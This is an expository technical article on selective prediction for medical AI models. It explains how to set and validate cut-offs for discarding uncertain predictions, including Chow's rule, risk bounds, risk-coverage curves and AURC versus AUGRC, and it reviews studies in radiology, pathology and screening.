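Many medical decisions have a threshold far from 0.5. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) argues that the threshold should follow from medical benefit and harm. In its example, the benefit of operating on a malignant tumour is nine times the harm of operating on a benign one, so surgery is the better choice when the probability of malignancy exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Clinicians from different countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40% for ADNEX, a model for ovarian tumours.

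If an unnecessary operation counts as a loss of 1 and a missed malignant tumour as a loss of 9, the expected loss is 1 − *q* with surgery and 9*q* without it, where *q* is the predicted probability of malignancy. A surgeon who minimises expected loss therefore operates when *q* is above 0.1. An entropy filter does not take this threshold into account.

| Probability of malignancy | Entropy (bits) | Better decision | Expected loss |
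|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.14 | No surgery | 0.18 |
| 0.10 | 0.47 | Either | 0.90 |
| 0.30 | 0.88 | Surgery | 0.70 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | Surgery | 0.50 |
| 0.85 | 0.61 | Surgery | 0.15 |

A cut-off of 0.5 bits keeps the prediction of 0.10, where the decision is evenly balanced and the expected loss is highest, but discards the prediction of 0.85, where surgery is clearly right. Hofman and colleagues' result that the best score is the expected loss also applies here, where the score is the smaller of 9*q* and 1 − *q*. For example, discarding cases that score above 0.6 removes probabilities between about 0.07 and 0.40.

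A model can also make no prediction when the interval around the probability straddles the threshold. *Logistic Regression Through the Veil of Imprecise Data* (2021) discusses this rule for a model that predicts death after an injury, and points out that making no prediction may not suit the decision. If the model selects patients for a major trauma centre, it may be safer to send everyone whose interval extends above the threshold. If a high-risk label leads to a life-altering treatment, doctors may prefer to apply the label only when the whole interval is above the threshold.

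### How the filter changes AUROC

Medical studies often report *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, instead of accuracy. AUROC is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counted as half. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random guessing gives 0.5 on average.

AUROC depends on how widely the scores are spread, even when every probability is correct. If half the patients have a true risk of 0.1 and half a risk of 0.9, a model that predicts these risks exactly has an AUROC of 0.90. Its AUROC would be only 0.55 if the risks were 0.45 and 0.55 and it still predicted them exactly. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* describes an example from practice, a comparison of studies in which the AUROC of a heart disease model rose by about 0.05 for every five-year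 increase in the standard deviation of the patients' ages.

An entropy filter keeps a group of cases whose scores are widely spread and discards those with scores close to 0.5. The two groups would therefore differ in AUROC even if the model were equally well calibrated in both.

*ECG-guided non-invasive estimation of pulmonary congestion in patients with heart failure* (Raghu, Schlesinger and colleagues, 2023) reports a gap of this kind. The network uses an electrocardiogram (ECG), age and sex to estimate the probability that a pressure reading from a heart catheter exceeds 18 mmHg, a sign of congestion in the lungs. The uncertainty score is the entropy of this probability. On test patients from the hospital that supplied the training data, AUROC was 0.86 for the 90% of predictions with the lowest entropy and 0.50 for the other 10%. The paper concludes that the score identifies predictions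 on which the model is likely to perform poorly.

We can roughly estimate how much of the gap follows from the narrow range of scores by imagining a model whose probabilities are perfectly calibrated and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The most uncertain tenth of its predictions have probabilities between 0.45 and 0.55.

| Group | First hospital | Second hospital | Imaginary calibrated model |
|---|---|---|---|
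| All predictions | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Below the 90th entropy percentile | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Top tenth | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Below the 75th entropy percentile | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Top quarter | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

The imaginary model reproduces nearly the whole gap at the first hospital. The remaining difference in the top tenth, 0.50 against 0.53, is well within chance for about 144 test records. The comparison is approximate, because an even spread implies that half of the readings are high, but 35.5% were. Still, an AUROC of 0.50 in this group is little evidence that the network handled these patients badly. If about half of them had high pressure, the predicted probabilities were right and the AUROC could hardly have been higher. A doctor would still learn little from a probability of 0.5, so there may be good reason to order another test.

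The results from the second hospital are less reassuring. Discarding the most uncertain tenth of predictions raised AUROC only from 0.81 to 0.82, and discarding the most uncertain quarter left it at 0.81. The imaginary model reaches 0.88 when a quarter is discarded. This suggests that the network's more confident predictions were less reliable at this hospital.

A better comparison uses the model's actual probabilities. van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2019), in *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters*, describe a measure called *model-based concordance*, which is the AUROC to expect if the predicted probabilities are correct. For a pair of patients *i* and *j*, the chance that *i* is positive and *j* negative is *q*ᵢ(1 − *q*ⱼ). Without ties, the expected AUROC is

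(sum of *q*ᵢ(1 − *q*ⱼ) over pairs with *q*ᵢ > *q*ⱼ) / (sum of *q*ᵢ(1 − *q*ⱼ) over all pairs)

where each pair of patients counts in both orders. The calculation needs no outcomes. Applied separately to retained and discarded patients, it gives the gap that the spread of scores alone would produce. If the observed AUROC of the discarded group falls clearly below its expected value, the model really does rank those patients worse than its probabilities imply.

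The band to discard for the highest AUROC among retained cases is not necessarily centred on 0.5. *AUC-based Selective Classification* (Pugnana and Ruggieri, 2022) derives a band whose removal raises AUROC, with limits that depend on the ranking of the cases and the share of positives. With an AUROC of 0.8 and 10% positives, the band runs from the score that 80% of positives exceed up to the 72nd percentile of all scores. If the probabilities are calibrated, that upper limit cannot be higher than 0.36, because otherwise the average probability would exceed 10%. A narrow band around 0.5 would therefore lie entirely above the limit, among the highest-scoring cases, which include many of the positives.

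## Setting the cut-off

An uncertainty score only ranks the predictions, so someone has to choose how many of the most uncertain ones to discard. Setting this cut-off requires labelled cases that were not used to train the model, because a model is more accurate and more confident on its training cases than it will be in use. The procedure has six steps.

1. Hold out labelled cases that played no part in training the model or in choosing between models.
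2. Run the finished model on them and record each case's uncertainty score and whether the prediction was right.
3. Sort the cases from least to most uncertain. At each position in the list, the cases so far are the ones that a cut-off at that score would retain. Their number gives the coverage and their errors give the selective risk (plotted against each other, these form a risk-coverage curve).
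4. Choose a position and write down its score.
5. Freeze that number, together with the model and the formula for the score.
6. Apply it once to fresh labelled cases, and report coverage and selective risk there.

*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) follows this order. It takes the loosest cut-off that gives 75% accuracy on validation questions, applies it unchanged to the test questions, and reports accuracy and coverage on both sets. Readers can then see how much accuracy and coverage drop on new data. If a paper reports these figures for only one set, readers cannot tell which data were used to choose the cut-off.

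### Choosing by cost

Let a wrong prediction cost 1 and a correct one nothing. Discarding a prediction costs *c*, whether or not it was right, because someone has to read the scan either way. If the predicted class has probability *p* of being right, retaining the prediction costs 1 − *p* on average and discarding it costs *c*. Retaining is at least as cheap when 1 − *p* ≤ *c*, so the filter should retain a prediction when

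*p* ≥ 1 − *c*

This is Chow's rule, named after an engineer who worked on cheque-reading machines. Some papers discard the borderline case, where the two sides are equal, but this makes no difference because both options then cost the same. One of these papers, *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), also lets *c* vary from case to case, which makes sense if, for example, a second reading costs more at night.

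Suppose a radiologist's reading costs 50 euros and a wrong diagnosis costs 500 euros on average. Then *c* is 0.1, and the filter retains predictions with a probability of at least 0.9. Retaining a prediction with a probability of 0.97 costs 0.03 × 500 = 15 euros on average, less than a reading. At a probability of 0.55, it costs 225 euros.

With two classes, the filter never discards anything if *c* is above 0.5, because the top probability cannot fall below 0.5. If *c* is below 0.5, at most one class can have a probability as high as 1 − *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses this to avoid estimating the probabilities. Its method trains one yes-or-no classifier per class to decide whether that class's probability exceeds 1 − *c*, and discards the case when every answer is no.

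Chow's rule compares a prediction's probability with a fixed cut-off, so the probabilities must be accurate, not just correctly ranked. With a penalty of 1 for an error and 0.1 for discarding a prediction, the cut-off is 0.9. If only 80% of the predictions made with a probability of 0.9 are correct, retaining one carries an average penalty of 0.2, twice the penalty for discarding it. Recalibration can correct this by lowering the probabilities of such predictions below the cut-off. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that nobody has the exact probabilities in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff between errors and discarded predictions when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate cut-off for each class. This can help if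 a model is overconfident when it predicts "healthy" but not when it predicts "diseased".

Another way to set the cut-off is to count errors and readings on the held-out cases, without using the probabilities. With *c* = 0.1, each reading counts as a tenth of an error. Keeping all 1,000 scans from the first example gives a total of 100, one for each error. Discarding the 200 most uncertain leaves 40 errors and adds 200 × 0.1 = 20 for the readings, for a total of 60. The best cut-off is the position in the sorted list with the lowest total, which is roughly where only 10% of the next few predictions to be discarded are wrong.

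Feng, Sondhi and colleagues (2019), in *Selective prediction-set models with coverage guarantees*, build the price into the training instead. Their model answers only when the expected loss is below

δ − λ / (density of training cases)

where δ is the cost of abstaining and λ is a penalty that the engineer tunes. The limit becomes stricter where training cases are sparse, so the model can also abstain on a patient of an unfamiliar kind whose outcome looks easy to predict.

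All of this assumes that someone can say how much worse an error is than a discarded case. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, doubt that anyone could sensibly do this for an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. The two may also be measured in different units, such as injuries for errors and working hours for discarded cases.

### Choosing by the share to discard

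If a radiologist has time to review 200 of every 1,000 scans, the hospital can set the cut-off at the 80th percentile of the uncertainty scores. Estimating that percentile requires no labels, so the hospital can use a large, recent sample of scans.

The sample must not come from the training data, however. In a CIFAR-10 experiment in *SelectiveNet* (2019), a cut-off on the highest class probability was set to retain 75% of the training images, but it retained only 64.16% of the test images. The network was probably more confident about images it had trained on, which made the cut-off too strict for new ones. The paper's own network, which learns to predict and abstain together, retained 80.17% with the same target. Taking the percentile from a separate set of unlabelled images corrects both errors.

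*Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration* (2024) gives a margin for the remaining uncertainty. With probability at least 1 − δ, coverage on future cases from the same source lies within

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2*n*))

of the coverage on a sample of *n* cases. For 1,000 cases and δ = 0.05, ε is 4.3 percentage points, and for 10,000 cases it is 1.4. A hospital that has to answer at least 80% of cases and has a sample of 1,000 should therefore loosen the cut-off until it retains 84.3% of the sample.

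Discarding a fixed share of predictions does not guarantee a particular error rate. If the cut-off discards the most uncertain 20%, it does so whether the model errs on 1% of its cases or 30%.

### Choosing by a target error rate

People may find it easier to agree on an error rate, such as "at most 2% of the answers may be wrong", than on a penalty for each discarded case. The best filter is then the one that keeps the most cases within that limit. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that a penalty, a minimum coverage and a maximum error rate all lead to the same kind of filter, which ranks cases by expected loss and keeps those below a threshold. The only possible complication is that, when many cases have the same score at the threshold, the filter may have to choose at random which of them to keep.

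Every target therefore implies a judgement about how bad discarding a prediction is compared with making an error. If a 2% target puts the cut-off at a top probability of 0.75 and the probabilities are calibrated, the hospital is acting as though discarding a prediction were a quarter as bad as making an error. If that ratio seems absurd, the hospital should reconsider the target.

For a 2% error target, setting the cut-off at the last position in the sorted list where the observed error rate is no more than 2% tends to retain too many cases, because luck has often kept the number of errors low at that position. Even at a position chosen in advance, the observed rate is only an estimate. Suppose a cut-off retains 500 held-out cases and 10 of them are wrong, an observed error rate of 2%. If the true rate were 3.4%, 5% of such samples would contain 10 errors or fewer, so the 95% upper bound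 on the true rate is about 3.4%.

| Errors | Retained cases | Observed rate | 95% upper bound | 99.5% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0% | 3.0% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 500 | 2% | 3.4% | 4.2% |
| 100 | 5,000 | 2% | 2.4% | 2.6% |

When there are no errors among the retained cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of those cases. Showing at this confidence level that the error rate is at most 1% therefore takes about 300 retained cases with no errors.

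### Guaranteeing the selective risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv's method builds this bound into the search for a cut-off. The user supplies a trained classifier, a score, a target error rate, *m* labelled cases and δ, the acceptable chance that the bound fails.

1. It sorts the cases by score and places the cut-off in the middle of the list.
2. It counts the retained cases, *n*, and the errors among them, *x*.
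3. It finds the error rate *b* at which *x* or fewer errors would occur with probability δ/*k*, where *k* is log₂ *m* rounded up. This means solving Σⱼ C(*n*, *j*) *b*ʲ (1 − *b*)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ/*k*, where *j* runs from 0 to *x* and C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* cases from *n*.
4. If *b* is below the target, it moves the cut-off to retain more cases, and otherwise to retain fewer. Each move halves the part of the list still to be searched.
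5. After *k* rounds, it returns the last cut-off and its bound.

With 1,000 cases, the program runs 10 rounds, and any of them could show a low error rate by chance. Dividing δ by 10 allows for this. If δ is 0.05, each round uses a 99.5% bound instead of a 95% one, which raises the bound for 10 errors in 500 from 3.4% to 4.2%. The method guarantees that the true selective risk is below the returned bound. That bound can exceed the target if the score ranks errors badly, so users should check it before quoting the target.

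Geifman and El-Yaniv set δ to 0.001. For CIFAR-10, they used about 5,000 images to find the cut-off and another 5,000 to test it, with a network that was right 93.5% of the time before filtering. With a target error rate of 1%, they kept 78.6% of the test images, and the network was wrong on 0.92% of those. On ImageNet, they used about 25,000 images for each purpose. With a 2% target, they could keep just 26% of the images, even with the better of their two networks, when only the network's first choice counted. The error rate on the test images stayed below the returned bound in every experiment they report.

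The guarantee holds for any score, but a poor score means discarding more predictions to meet it. On ImageNet at 60% coverage, about 10% of the retained predictions were wrong when the score was the highest class probability, and more than 20% were wrong when it was the variance between dropout runs.

The method assumes that the labelled cases and all future cases are independent draws from the same distribution, so ten scans of one patient do not count as ten cases, and the bound can fail when a new scanner is introduced. The user must also fix the model and the score before using the labelled cases. The bound applies to the average error rate over all retained cases, so the rate in a small group of patients can be far higher.

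A filter can also meet its target by answering almost nobody. Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, bound three quantities at once: the selective risk, the coverage, and the value of the answers minus a penalty for the discarded cases. Their method needs three separate datasets, one to train the model, another to list candidate settings and fix the limits, and a third for certification.

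For each candidate, the program scores every retained case in the third set as its loss minus the target risk, and every discarded case as 0. If the upper bound on the average score is 0 or less, the selective risk meets the target. The program returns the candidate with the highest guaranteed net value among those that pass this test and reach the minimum coverage. If none does both, it returns "infeasible", which can keep a hospital from settling for the least bad cut-off.

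The certificate remains valid after this search, but it also assumes independent cases from one distribution, and it requires at least

32 × ln(32*m*/δ) / (minimum coverage)

cases in the third set, where *m* is now the number of candidates. With 35 candidates and δ = 0.05, this is about 640 cases for a minimum coverage of 50% and 3,200 for 10%. Having enough cases does not ensure that any candidate will pass. In one test on labelling every pixel of a photograph, Yu and Liu could certify coverage 22 percentage points higher than with an older type of bound, but in another the older bound did better.

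### Four common mistakes

If researchers choose the cut-off on the test data, they can set it to exclude the errors they see there, so the accuracy on the retained predictions partly reflects their knowledge of the test results. Signs of this are that a paper mentions no separate data for choosing the cut-off, or that the filter hits its target exactly on the test set. Rabanser's thesis plots some results both ways, with the cut-off computed on a validation set and on the test set.

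*Uncertainty-informed deep learning models enable high-confidence predictions for digital histopathology* (Dolezal, Srisuwananukorn and colleagues, 2022) reports this mistake in several earlier studies of tissue slides and calls it a form of data leakage. Dolezal and colleagues used *nested cross-validation* to set the cut-off for their own network, which distinguishes two types of lung cancer. Ordinary cross-validation divides the data into parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the others. Dolezal and colleagues also divided each training set into five parts, found the best cut-off in each of the five inner tests, and used the highest of these for whole slides, so the slides in the outer test did not influence the cut-off.

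Fixed cut-offs were then tested on patients from outside the training collection. In a group of 416 patients, a standard network classified 85.3% correctly, while the network with the filter classified 97.5% of those it retained correctly. In 186 patients from the Mayo Clinic, accuracy rose from 94.1% for all patients to 100% for those retained. Depending on the amount of training data, the filter retained 66% to 100% of the first group and 71% to 95% of the second. Some of the gain may come from ignoring the uncertain parts of each slide, which the filtered network also does, rather than from discarding patients.

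They chose the cut-off that maximised Youden's index, which is the share of wrong predictions discarded plus the share of correct predictions retained, minus 1. For the 1,000 scans it is 0.60 + 0.84 − 1 = 0.44. Using the index implicitly sets the penalty for discarding a prediction relative to the penalty for a wrong one. The index rises as long as the next predictions to be discarded have a higher error rate than the model's overall rate, so maximising it amounts to using Chow's rule with *c* equal to that overall rate. If a model is wrong 2% of the time, this would discard predictions that have a 97% chance of being right.

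Another mistake is to recompute the percentile on each new batch of cases, which turns the cut-off into a quota. The system then discards 20% of predictions even if every scan is clear, and keeps 80% even if the scanner is faulty. The same scan can pass in one batch and fail in another because of the other patients' scans. Coverage of exactly 80% on every dataset is a sign of this mistake. A quota can be a sensible way to ration a radiologist's time, but an error rate measured at the old cut-off no longer applies. *Tailored for Real-World* avoids the problem by fixing three confidence cut-offs for its pathology system in advance, using data from a single reference laboratory.

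Trying many cut-offs and reporting the best one also makes the result look better than it is, even if each cut-off was valid on its own. *Replicable Conformal Prediction* (2026) gives a formula for a similar case in conformal prediction. Suppose ten teams each use a separate 1,000 cases to set a threshold, so that their sets of possible labels contain the true label 90% of the time. If someone picks the lowest of the ten thresholds because it gives the smallest sets, those sets are expected to contain the true label only about 88.5% of the time. With 100 cases per team, this drops to about 85%. An oddly precise cut-off given without a reason, such as 0.137, is therefore suspicious. Listing the candidates beforehand and dividing δ by their number corrects the problem. With 20 candidates and δ = 0.05, 10 errors in 500 retained cases give an upper bound of about 4.5% on the error rate.

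The last mistake is to ignore a change in the discard rate. If a filter normally discards 20% of cases, it should discard between about 175 and 225 of the next 1,000. If it discards 350, the new cases differ from the old ones, and the guarantee on the error rate no longer holds. Monitoring the discard rate requires no labels. *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (2023) shows why the figures for retained cases are not enough. On a dataset of heart volumes, a filter for unusual inputs discarded about 29% of cases, yet the share of predicted ranges that contained the true value rose only from about 73% to 75%.

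### Filters that discarded most patients

Valeriano, Kohan Marzagão and colleagues (2025), in *Filtering instances and rejecting predictions to obtain reliable models in healthcare*, chose their cut-offs on validation data and tested them on separate data, but some of their filters still discarded nearly everyone. They used Brazilian records to predict which dengue patients would need a hospital bed, which requests for a specialist appointment a doctor would approve, and which COVID-19 patients would become severely ill. Their method removes the hardest cases from the training data, trains a model on the rest, and discards predictions whose top probability is below a cut-off. They chose both settings to minimise

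4 × (1 − F1) + share discarded + (1 − average confidence)

where F1 is a measure of correctness that gives both classes equal weight. To see what the cut-off did by itself, they also applied it to a model trained on all the cases.

| Test data | Cut-off | Discarded, hardest training cases removed | Discarded, all training cases kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dengue | 0.94 | 16% | 62% |
| Specialist requests | 0.82 | 8% | 69% |
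| COVID-19 | 0.88 | 13% | 100% |

The last column shows what can happen when a cut-off chosen for one model is used with another. In validation tests on the COVID-19 data, the model trained on all cases never reached a confidence of 0.7, so a cut-off of 0.88 was bound to discard almost everything. Anyone who checked the range of its scores would have seen this before the test.

The low discard rates in the other column may reflect overconfidence. For specialist requests, the average confidence of the retained predictions was 97%, but only about 71% of them were right. Removing hard cases from the training data had made the model more confident without making it much more accurate, and the cost formula rewards confidence whether or not it is justified. Valeriano and colleagues report that Brazil's public health system is using the model in a closely monitored trial.

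They also tried an uncertainty score from an ensemble. On the dengue data, discarding nothing was then the best choice under the cost formula. On the specialist requests, one setting kept only about 18 of 2,151 cases, all predicted "deny", and 17 of these predictions were right. That is an accuracy of 94%, but with one error in 18 cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is about 24%.

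## Measuring the result with the discarded cases counted

Accuracy on the retained cases is hard to interpret without the coverage, which is the share of cases retained, and the two figures together describe only one cut-off. Researchers compare uncertainty scores by plotting the results for every cut-off. They also have to count what happens to the discarded cases to find out whether patients benefit.

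### Drawing and reading the curve

A *risk-coverage curve* shows the selective risk at each level of coverage. Suppose a classifier labels ten scans, sorted from least to most uncertain, and gets the fifth and sixth wrong. The curve stays at 0 up to 40% coverage, rises to 20% at 50% coverage and 33% at 60%, then falls to 20% at full coverage. The right-hand end is always the classifier's overall error rate. The left-hand end depends on very few cases, so a single error there can raise the curve sharply.

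An *accuracy-rejection curve* contains the same information, but plots accuracy on the retained cases against the share discarded. With a useful score, accuracy rises as the filter discards more cases.

The usual summary is the area under the risk-coverage curve, or *AURC*. For *N* cases it is the average height of the curve,

AURC = (1/*N*) Σₖ *R*ₖ

where *R*ₖ is the error rate among the *k* least uncertain predictions. Lower is better, and the ten scans give 0.149. The area under the accuracy-rejection curve is one minus this number.

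If many predictions have the same score, their order in the file affects the curve, so *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, averages over all orders of the tied cases. Cross-validation creates another problem because it trains a separate model for each part of the data, and a score of 0.1 may not mean the same thing for each model. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) therefore computes the area under the curve separately for each part, and warns that a curve drawn from the pooled predictions can have a quite different area.

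### Random order, highest probability and perfect order

Discarding predictions at random gives, on average, a flat line at the overall error rate. A score whose curve lies above that line is worse than discarding at random. A score can also be compared with the highest class probability of a single network. Traub and colleagues tested 13 scores on six image datasets and on altered versions of them, and none consistently beat the highest class probability. Averaging the probabilities over dropout runs improved that score in most settings.

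The third comparison is with a perfect ordering, whose curve stays at 0 until coverage exceeds the classifier's accuracy. With 90% accuracy and 1,000 cases, the AURC is 0.0052 for the perfect order and 0.1 for random order. The *prediction rejection ratio* rates a score on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. Kumar, Ozaki and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?*, used it on six programs that turn sentences into graphs of their meaning. The best program averaged 0.265 over all the scores and settings they tried. Another fell below zero when the scores compared ten candidate graphs per sentence, so discarding the graphs rated most uncertain made the rest worse on average.

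Rabanser and Papernot call the distance between the perfect curve and the real one the *selective classification gap*. They proved that the gap is no larger than the sum of the causes they list, such as noise in the data, the limits of the model and ranking error. They then varied some of these causes separately. On artificial data, the gap widened when they added noise or used a model too simple for the task. On photographs, the gap was wider for images whose labels human annotators disagreed about, and narrower for larger networks.

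They also compared ways to improve the score on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Temperature scaling, a common recalibration method that divides a network's raw outputs by a constant, barely changed the gap, while ensembles of five networks narrowed it most. Part of that improvement may come from the ensembles' higher accuracy, since Traub and colleagues note that subtracting the perfect area does not fully remove the effect of accuracy from AURC.

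An engineer can check for ranking error by training a second model to predict which of the first model's answers are wrong. If the second model predicts errors better than the uncertainty score does, a better ranking is possible. If it doesn't, more data or a larger network may help more than a new score. But the causes are hard to separate completely, because a larger network often ranks its predictions better too.

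### Dividing by all cases

In the example of 1,000 scans, 40 of the 800 retained predictions were silent failures, which gave a selective risk of 5%. *Generalised risk* divides the same 40 failures by all 1,000 cases, which gives 4%. This is the chance that a new patient will receive a wrong answer that looks reliable, before anyone knows whether the prediction will pass the cut-off. Generalised risk equals selective risk multiplied by coverage.

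Traub and colleagues argue that selective risk suits a single cut-off but should not be averaged over all cut-offs, because the average depends too much on a few confident errors. The ten scans in the table illustrate this with two scores, one that ranks the two errors fifth and sixth and another that ranks them first and tenth.

| Scans retained | Selective risk, errors 5th and 6th | Selective risk, errors 1st and 10th | Generalised risk, errors 5th and 6th | Generalised risk, errors 1st and 10th |
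|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 25% | 0% | 10% |
| 5 | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| 6 | 33% | 17% | 20% | 10% |
| 9 | 22% | 11% | 20% | 10% |
| 10 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

With either score, a random wrong prediction is more uncertain than a random correct one exactly half the time, which is no better than chance. But the AURC is 0.149 for the first score and 0.303 for the second, compared with 0.2 for random order. The average generalised risk is the same for both.

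The imbalance grows with the number of cases. Among 1,000 predictions, an error in first place adds 0.0075 to AURC, about 11 times as much as an error in 500th place and more than 100 errors in the last 100 places combined. An error in first place adds only about twice as much to the average generalised risk as one in 500th place.

Traub and colleagues compared two networks on CIFAR-10. One learned during training to produce its own confidence score, and the other used predictive entropy from dropout runs. The first was more accurate and better at ranking its errors, but the second had the better AURC. This happened because of a handful of the first network's 446 errors, all on photographs that were ambiguous or mislabelled. AURC can therefore penalise a model heavily for labelling errors in the test data.

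Their replacement is the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve, or *AUGRC*. When every error counts the same, it depends on only two numbers:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½ (1 − acc)²

Here acc is the accuracy over all cases, and AUROC is the chance that a random wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty score than a random correct one. This AUROC measures how well the score detects errors, not how well the classifier detects disease. With an accuracy of 0.9 and an AUROC of 0.85, AUGRC is 0.15 × 0.09 + 0.005 = 0.0185. Sorting the cases in random order would give 0.05, and sorting them perfectly would give 0.005. An AUGRC of 0.0185 means that if someone placed the cut-off at a random point in the sorted list, an average of 1.85% of all cases would become silent failures.

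The formula also shows why AUROC by itself is not enough. A classifier with an accuracy of 0.95 and an AUROC of only 0.70 has an AUGRC of 0.0155, which is better than 0.0185 because the classifier makes half as many errors, even though its score is worse at finding them.

Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed which scores ranked in the top three on five of the six datasets. But a large change in rank can reflect a small difference in performance. On BREEDS, a dataset of photographs, predictive entropy from dropout runs fell from fourth place to ninth, but the scores ranked fourth to ninth by AUGRC all had values between 0.00686 and 0.00698, a difference of about one silent failure in 8,000 cases.

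Either area is less useful to a hospital that has already chosen its coverage. Toure and Stephens point out that a score can have a good area because it does well at coverages of 50% to 70%, but do worse than its rival at the 80% that the hospital uses. *ShiftGuard* reports selective risk at coverages of 50%, 70%, 80% and 90% alongside the area. The curve also treats all errors alike unless the researchers weight them differently. *UtilityBench* (2026), which studies language models, proves that two systems can have the same selective risk at every coverage even though one is more confident about its most serious errors.

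### A filter tested on 150 patients

In *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation*, Keerthana and Hussain (2026) trained a network to use twelve measurements to sort patients into five groups, such as sickle-cell disease and cystic fibrosis. They used a public dataset of 1,000 records and could not confirm whether it describes real patients. They ran the network 100 times with dropout on 150 test records and divided the predictions into thirds by predictive entropy.

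| Third | Cases | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least uncertain | 50 | 3 | 94% |
| Middle | 50 | 1 | 98% |
| Most uncertain | 50 | 6 | 88% |
| All | 150 | 10 | 93.3% |

Discarding the most uncertain third raises accuracy from 93.3% to 96%, but 4 of the 10 errors remain. Discarding the middle third as well lowers accuracy to 94%, barely above the original 93.3%.

Keerthana and Hussain conclude that the filter makes the predictions more reliable, but the evidence is weak because it rests on ten errors. If the score carried no information, six or more of the ten would fall in the most uncertain third about 7% of the time. With 4 errors in 100 retained cases, the true retained accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 90% to 99%, a range that includes the original 93.3%. The difference between the two retained thirds, three errors against one, could easily be chance.

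They also report an AURC of 0.0662 and describe it as better than random discarding. Random order would give 10/150, or 0.0667, so the score is less than 1% of the way from random to perfect. The AURC is this close to random, despite the visible gain at 67% coverage, probably because at least one of the three errors in the first third is among the 20 least uncertain predictions, where it counts heavily. The filter looks better under AUGRC. If errors are scattered evenly within each third, AUGRC is about 0.027, compared with 0.033 for random order, and AUROC is about 0.61.

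Counting the errors can also show that a reported figure is impossible. The paper reports 94.8% to 100% accuracy at 90% coverage. At that coverage the filter discards only 15 cases, all from the most uncertain third. The four errors in the other two thirds therefore remain, so accuracy cannot exceed 131/135, or 97%.

A different model might have made the filter unnecessary. In cross-validation on all 1,000 records, a random forest was right 95.5% of the time without discarding anyone, compared with 94.3% for the network. The 96% comes from a different test, so the comparison is rough, but a paper that proposes a filter should show that a better classifier would not achieve the same result.

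### Accuracy of the whole process

Someone or something has to deal with the discarded cases. If *c* is the coverage, then

whole-process accuracy = *c* × retained accuracy + (1 − *c*) × *h*

where *h* is the accuracy of whoever handles the rest. For the 1,000 scans, *c* is 0.8 and retained accuracy is 95%.

| Accuracy on the discarded scans (*h*) | Accuracy of the whole process |
|---|---|
| 100% | 96% |
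| 90% | 94% |
| 70% | 90% |
| 60% | 88% |
| 0% (nobody reads them) | 76% |

The classifier was right on 70% of the discarded scans, so the filter improves the whole process only if the radiologist does better than that on these scans. A radiologist's average accuracy over all scans is the wrong figure to use, because scans that are hard for the classifier may be hard for people too.

Comparing with random discarding also shows how much the uncertainty score contributes here. Suppose the hospital in the genetic-disease example sends the most uncertain third of cases for a laboratory test that is always right. Accuracy rises from 93.3% to 97.3%. Sending a random third would raise it to 95.6% on average, so more than half of the improvement comes from the test rather than the uncertainty score.

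Konuk, Welch and colleagues measured *h* directly in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*. They trained networks to classify ovarian tumours on ultrasound images from 3,652 patients in eight countries, and had about 14 doctors assess each case. Like the network, the doctors made more errors on the cases where the network was unsure. They made fewer errors than the network on the least certain cases, but more on the cases where it was confident.

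Konuk and colleagues therefore add the doctors' errors to the silent failures and divide by all cases, which gives a *joint risk-coverage curve*. This curve has a lowest point, beyond which sending more cases to doctors makes the whole process worse, whereas an ordinary risk-coverage curve with a good score suggests that discarding more is always better. For scans from ultrasound machines that the network had not seen in training, the best combination of doctors and network improved F1, a measure that balances missed cancers against false alarms, by about 4% over either alone, and it needed only a quarter of the doctors' time.

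The joint curve can also change which score looks best. Temperature scaling was unremarkable by AURC but gave the best results when combined with doctors at hospitals included in the network's training data. But Konuk and colleagues appear to have picked the best point on each curve after seeing the results, so a cut-off fixed in advance would probably do somewhat worse. They suggest reporting the area only over realistic coverages, such as 50% to 100%.

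A Dutch team led by Sarah Verboom fixed its cut-offs in advance in a study of breast cancer screening, described in RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation*. The team used half of 41,469 past examinations to set the cut-offs and the other half to test the result. When the entropy of the predicted probability of cancer was low, the program alone classified the examination. Otherwise, two radiologists read the images, as usual.

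The program decided 38% of the examinations. The whole process found 6.6 cancers and recalled 23.6 women per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 and 23.9 when two radiologists read every examination. These figures count everyone, so passing difficult cases to radiologists cannot inflate them. Verboom told AuntMinnieEurope, in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, that radiologists also made more mistakes on examinations where the program's predictions were uncertain. The process also had silent failures. In one case, whose images appear in Healthcare in Europe, the program predicted with confidence that a woman did not need to be recalled, although radiologists had found an early breast cancer at her screening.

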